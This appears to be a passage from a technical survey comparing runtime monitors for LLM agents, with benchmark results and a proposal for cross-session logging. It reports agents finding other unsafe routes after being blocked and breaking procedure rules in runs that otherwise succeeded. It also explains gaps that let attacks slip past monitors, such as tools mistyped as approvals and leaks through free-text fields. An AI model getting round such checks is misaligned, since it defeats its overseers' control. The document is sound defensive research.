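*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) monitors groups of cooperating agents. Before each message or tool call, it adds the proposed action to the log of earlier actions and runs MonPoly on the result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes earlier, checking a tool call while the model is still generating it and making the model try again if the call would break a rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules both to score finished runs and to check calls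 before they execute.

*VIGIL* enforces the written instructions in agent skills, which are packages that also contain scripts and tools. An LLM translates the instructions into temporal rules. An SMT solver, which tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, then checks each pending call against these rules.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent. Each of its contracts pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid limits, the agent must keep refunds within them.

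*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later. It expresses the rule in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the possible futures of a state. It computes the probability with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

| System | Logic | Variables over data | Response | Does monitor state outlast a session? |
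|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maris | MFOTL | Yes | Blocks, masks fields or warns | Agents share an event history, but the tests used it only within single tasks |
| Agent-C | First-order rules with "before" and "after" | Yes | Makes the model generate another call | No, but rules can query the tools' stored data |
| AgentLTL | First-order LTL on finite traces | Yes | Scores, warns or blocks | No |
| *VIGIL* | Six temporal forms on finite traces | A variable can link two events | Blocks | No |
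| ContrAgent | LTL on finite traces | No, but rules can use counters and stored values | Blocks, redirects or asks a person | No |
| ProbGuard | CTL with a Markov chain | No | Alerts or halts | Only the learned model |

LoopHarness and NeuroTaint do carry state between sessions, but neither takes its rules in temporal logic.

### How the missing state would matter

Some of these systems would evaluate a cross-session rule incorrectly even if an operator could write it. ContrAgent starts each session with an empty history and fresh counters, so a limit of two transfers would allow two in every session. Xiao and colleagues define a session to also include a table of stored facts, such as the caller's identity. An operator could load facts from earlier sessions into that table, but someone would have to decide which facts to save.

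*VIGIL* treats any event missing from the current run's record as not having happened. This is reasonable for a rule such as "validate each file before using it" if the agent produces and uses the file in one run. But *VIGIL* would also treat an approval from an earlier session as never given.

ProbGuard predicts from the current state alone. That state is a set of yes-or-no statements, so an earlier session can affect the prediction only if one of them records what happened. Recording whether the stove is on would be enough for a household agent, but there is no comparably short list of statements for a memory store with millions of entries.

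Maris comes closest to what a cross-session rule needs, because it uses MFOTL and keeps a history of events. But for rules about the past, it reruns MonPoly on the whole history for every proposed action. The 1,000 tenants in the earlier storage example would produce about 20 million events a day. At 800,000 events per second, rereading one day's events would delay each action by 25 seconds. An operator could avoid this by leaving MonPoly running and sending it only the new events, since its tables already hold what the rule needs from the old ones.

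Agent-C can use information from earlier sessions if a tool has stored it. One of its rules requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and checks the shop's database to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. A similar rule could look up the owner of a memory entry, much as V8 uses ownership labels.

### How well did the monitors block violations?

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three applications with 20 tasks each: contacting hospital patients, planning a supply chain and booking travel. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. One hospital rule hides patients' names and phone numbers from agents that do not need them. Without Maris, this information reached a compromised agent in 80% of tasks when the agent only listened, and in 75% when it also tried to manipulate the other agents. In the travel application, the hotel agent obtained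 unnecessary personal details in every task.

With Maris, no attack succeeded in these tests, and the agents still completed every task. The average delay was 4.87%, ranging from 1.1% for the supply chain to 9.3% for travel. Travel bookings needed 61 checks on average, compared with 3 for a supply-chain question.

The researchers also tested rules about time and consent. One lets the hospital's agent send messages only if it has queried the patient database within the past hour. Another, similar to the permission clause in V5, allows access to a supplier's data only while the supplier's consent is in force. The researchers created violations by shifting timestamps or inserting a revocation, and Maris blocked all of them.

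These results mainly show that the implementation works. The monitor masks the same fields whose exposure counts as a successful attack, so the attack success rate should be near 0% if the monitor receives every message. Maris also requires agents to communicate in messages with predefined fields. If an agent wrote a patient's phone number into a general comments field, a rule about the phone field would not catch it.

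Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. They measured conformance, which is how consistently the agent followed the rules, and utility, which is the share of tasks it completed while following them.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
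|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports the same conformance but lower utility scores, which rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Both versions show utility gains of roughly three to five percentage points. These gains are more informative than the 100% conformance, which we should expect from a gate that rejects every call its rules forbid. Blocking a call can increase utility because the agent may then find a permitted way to finish the task.

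Agent-C improved conformance more for models with downloadable weights. Their average conformance was about 38% without a guardrail, 74% with DynaGuard, which uses an LLM to judge compliance, and 82% with AgentSpec, which uses rules triggered by particular actions. With Agent-C, it was again 100%.

Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which tests whether customer-service agents follow operating procedures, to measure how blocking affects both tasks the procedures permit and tasks they forbid. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains, using an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

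| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second LLM blocked almost as many permitted tasks as forbidden ones. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked well for short procedures, but with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. On a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The contracts came from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test measures how well ContrAgent enforces correct rules, not how it would perform with a company's vaguer policy.

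ContrAgent gave less complete protection against attackers. In recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, it would have reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, while wrongly blocking 0.8% of legitimate work. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, the attacker's text only distracted the agent or changed its written answer, which a monitor of tool calls cannot prevent.

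### What happens to the agent after a block?

Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a violation. With "block and warn", the harness rejects the violating call once but allows it if the agent repeats it unchanged. With "soft block", the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule. They ran seven models 360 times in each setting, on 12 kinds of procedure that used artificial arithmetic tools. The score is the weighted share of rules the agent followed.

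| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn improved five of the seven scores. Soft block gave the lowest score for three models, partly because an agent that must stop cannot correct its mistakes or finish the remaining steps. These scores do not measure how much harm each setting would prevent. If the forbidden call would disclose another tenant's record, allowing it on the second attempt is unacceptable, even if the average score improves.

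Blocking an unsafe action can also push an agent towards another one. In a review, Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this loss the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence comes from one study. Agent-C did much better on the same benchmark, perhaps because its rules covered more of the unsafe routes and it led the model to a permitted call.

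Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found a similar trade-off with warnings. They tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's prompt. The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

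In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead at its most lenient threshold. The driving software did not use an LLM, so this result is better evidence for the prediction method than for its use on LLM agents. The researchers also learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far fewer than they would need to formally guarantee the model's accuracy.

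### Finding violations in real runs

*VIGIL* includes a comparison on 152 real agent runs. The researchers had labelled 72 of them as breaking a skill's written instructions and 80 as following them.

| Method | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| *VIGIL* | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge with the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which limits individual tool calls | 40 | 47 |
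| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Referring to particular values made a large difference. When the researchers removed the arguments of tool calls from the monitor's input, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. In one run, an agent was instructed to validate its estimate of a camera's motion before using it to find moving objects in a video, but it validated only the final output. A rule that requires only some earlier validation could miss this error, while a rule with a variable can require the agent to validate the same item that it uses.

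Some errors came from the log and others from the translation. The monitor missed one violation because a script created an archive and deleted the original file without any separate tool call. It raised one false alarm because the LLM translated a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about any calendar change.

The researchers also ran the monitor on 216 executions of published skills, with simulated versions of external programs. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one, an agent ran deployment commands after failing to confirm that the required version of a program was installed.

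Without a monitor of this kind, rule violations can go unnoticed when an agent reaches the correct result. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs in which Claude 3.7 had reached the correct final result. In 97% to 99% of them, the agent had broken at least one rule, usually a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. That violation is fairly harmless, but a test that checks only the final result would also miss a serious one.

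### Replaying recorded attacks through MonPoly

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests how well a few general rules work, using attacks that other researchers recorded rather than live agents. The researchers convert each recorded run into a trace of typed events, run MonPoly or an equivalent checker on it, and compare the alarms with the benchmark's labels.

They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action:

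- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating or reconfiguring a device

The violation formula for the first is:

```
destructive(a) AND NOT (ONCE approved(a))
```

One recorded run contains four calls: a search, a read, a confirmation of a deletion and the deletion. The conversion drops the search and the read, leaving an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly raises no alarm. In another run, the agent exports data without earlier approval, and MonPoly raises an alarm.

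The attacks came mainly from two collections, STAC and AgentDojo. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own but the chain ends in a harmful step. AgentDojo contains thousands of recorded runs, and the main analysis used the GPT-4o runs. A third collection, R-Judge, contains agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
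|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

A gate with these error rates would be unusable in most deployments. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, about 98% of the alarms would be false. The researchers suggest using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

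The alarms often came early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule matched before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it matched at that call. The median lead was only one tool call. Some of the early alarms may have been largely unrelated to the attack, since the same rules matched so many benign runs.

The detection rate on R-Judge was low for a different reason: many of its unsafe records involve harmful advice, misinformation or a privacy leak in the text, while the sequence of tool calls looks normal. Xiao and colleagues achieved an F1 score of 91.8% on the same records, compared with about 34% for the five general rules. They had built their contracts from R-Judge's list of risks, and their predicates can search the text for patterns. The difference is therefore due more to the rules and predicates than to MonPoly.

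### Why the general rules only checked action types

The temporal part of the five rules had almost no effect on the results. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval event, so "NOT (ONCE approved(a))" was always true. The first formula then reduces to:

```
destructive(a)
```

A simple list of risky tools would have produced the same alarms. A monitor that restarted with every call would have produced them too.

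In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because those tasks normally involve moving money. In its travel tasks, where agents seldom pay or send anything, they flagged 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Across the 22 models with recorded runs, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the share of benign runs flagged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

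### Rules tied to a known payee

The researchers then wrote a rule that depends on the history of the run. It flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account's records:

```
transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))
```

Suppose an agent reads an email, looks up past transactions and sends money. The formula matches if the agent pays an account number that appeared only in an attacker's email, but not if it pays a supplier from the transaction list. The formula needs the variable p to distinguish these cases, because the list will usually contain some known payee in both.

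| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The first two rows come from banking tasks, and the other two from office tasks. Compared with the general payment rule, the payee rule cut the benign firing rate from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection by about nine percentage points. There were only 25 benign banking runs, so the number flagged fell from 11 to 6. A larger sample of 700 benign banking runs from many models gives firmer evidence, with 75 fewer false alarms. The payee rule could not have increased false alarms, because it can match only where the general payment rule does.

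The improvement is smaller when all five rules run together. In the larger sample, replacing the payment and export rules with their more precise versions lowered the benign firing rate across all four kinds of AgentDojo task from 29.0% to 24.2%. Many benign runs still triggered one of the other rules.

A monitor that kept its table of payees across sessions could also avoid false alarms about suppliers the agent paid last week. But the table has to be trustworthy. Attackers could fool a naive check of where a payee's details came from. Accepting only details returned by the agent's own lookups removed the weakness the researchers tested.

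### Errors before the monitor starts

The researchers used keywords in the tools' names to convert tool calls to typed events. To measure this method's accuracy, they labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the attack results. The method assigned exactly the right type to 47 of them (87.0%). Counted over the separate types, its precision was 0.90 and its recall was 0.84.

Giving a tool the wrong type can greatly reduce detection. The list of approval words initially included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so the program treated tools such as "invite user to Slack" as approvals. Each call to one of these tools suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting the mistake raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

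The overall results also depend on how types are assigned. With three alternative assignments, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the benign firing rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The assignment with the highest detection also had the highest benign firing rate.

Four monitors flagged the same 347 cases on the STAC chains: MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon, the independently developed DejaVu, and a simple program written for the study. This agreement makes an error in evaluating the formula very unlikely. But all four received their events from the same conversion program, so they would have repeated any error in the tool types.

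### What the logs lack

To learn which rules the three collections could support, the researchers counted how often each kind of information appeared:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identifier of the object | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
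| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after an action | None | None | None |

The logs also have no session identifiers, so a monitor cannot use them to check V2, which requires an entry to come from a different session, or V7, which has a deadline in days.

Because the timestamps were missing, the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. MonPoly gave the expected results on these logs. With a 24-hour limit, for example, it allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after consent. These tests confirm that MFOTL can express such rules and that MonPoly evaluates them correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents break them.

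Better extraction would not recover the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user has no later opportunity to approve anything. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, and a search of their text found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 chains. In only 3 of those chains, the language came before the harmful step, where it could have affected a gate's decision.

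As a control, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs. τ-bench's policy requires agents to get confirmation before changing a customer's data, and its runs average 7.08 user messages. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user explicitly gave permission before such a change. Approvals can therefore appear in agent logs if the test gives users a chance to respond. The researchers could not use τ-bench to measure detection because it has no attack labels. A benchmark that combined its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels would allow a much better test of the approval rules.

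### The proposed twelve fields

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| When the event happened and in which session | timestamp, session_id |
| Who acted and with what tool | actor, tool |
| What the agent did, and to what | action, object, recipient |
| Where the data came from and whether to trust it | source, trust_domain |
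| Which approval covered the action | approval_id |
| What the action changed | state_before, state_after |

The harness has all this information when it executes a tool call, so recording it should take little extra work. The researchers add that fields alone are not enough. If a test never lets the user approve anything, approval_id will always be empty. If every test is a single independent run, session_id will only give each run its own number.

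### What a cross-session benchmark would have to record

The twelve fields would support some of the formulas for memory but not all of them:

| What the log must show | Formula | Do the twelve fields show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which session wrote or retrieved an entry | V2 | Yes, if the harness logs memory operations as events |
| The acting tenant and the record's owner | V1 | Not reliably, because neither has its own field |
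| All the entries behind a new one | V6 | Only if "source" can hold a list |
| When a permission began and ended | V5 | Yes, if the harness logs revocations as events |
| Whether a requested read succeeded | V4 | No, because a successful read and a refused one both leave the data unchanged |
| That a deadline passed while the agent was idle | V7 | Only if the log also contains clock events |

A benchmark for V6 should also give each version of an entry its own identifier and keep a single ordered log across all the sessions of a test case. Each case needs a memory store that actually persists across sessions, with unrelated sessions between the one that plants an entry and the one that uses it. *MemHarmBench* already has cases of this kind, though they test whether an agent follows a planted rule rather than whether it reads another tenant's data. The AppWorld experiments by So and colleagues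 provide another part of the benchmark, since they identify whose account each call enters.

The benchmark also needs harmless cases that end in the same tool call as the harmful ones. In one pair, the accountant could request a cross-tenant read in the harmless case, while an old note could prompt it in the harmful case. A monitor that checks only the type of the last action would treat both the same, so it could not score well by flagging every cross-tenant read. Other pairs could differ only in whether B had revoked its permission in an earlier session.

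Researchers would need about 300 independent harmless histories without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor flags fewer than 1% of such histories. The replay study had 123 benign AgentDojo runs from GPT-4o, and each covered only one task.

Labels for a rule about what an entry caused cannot come from the log alone, so the benchmark would have to save the agent's memory before each session to allow replays.
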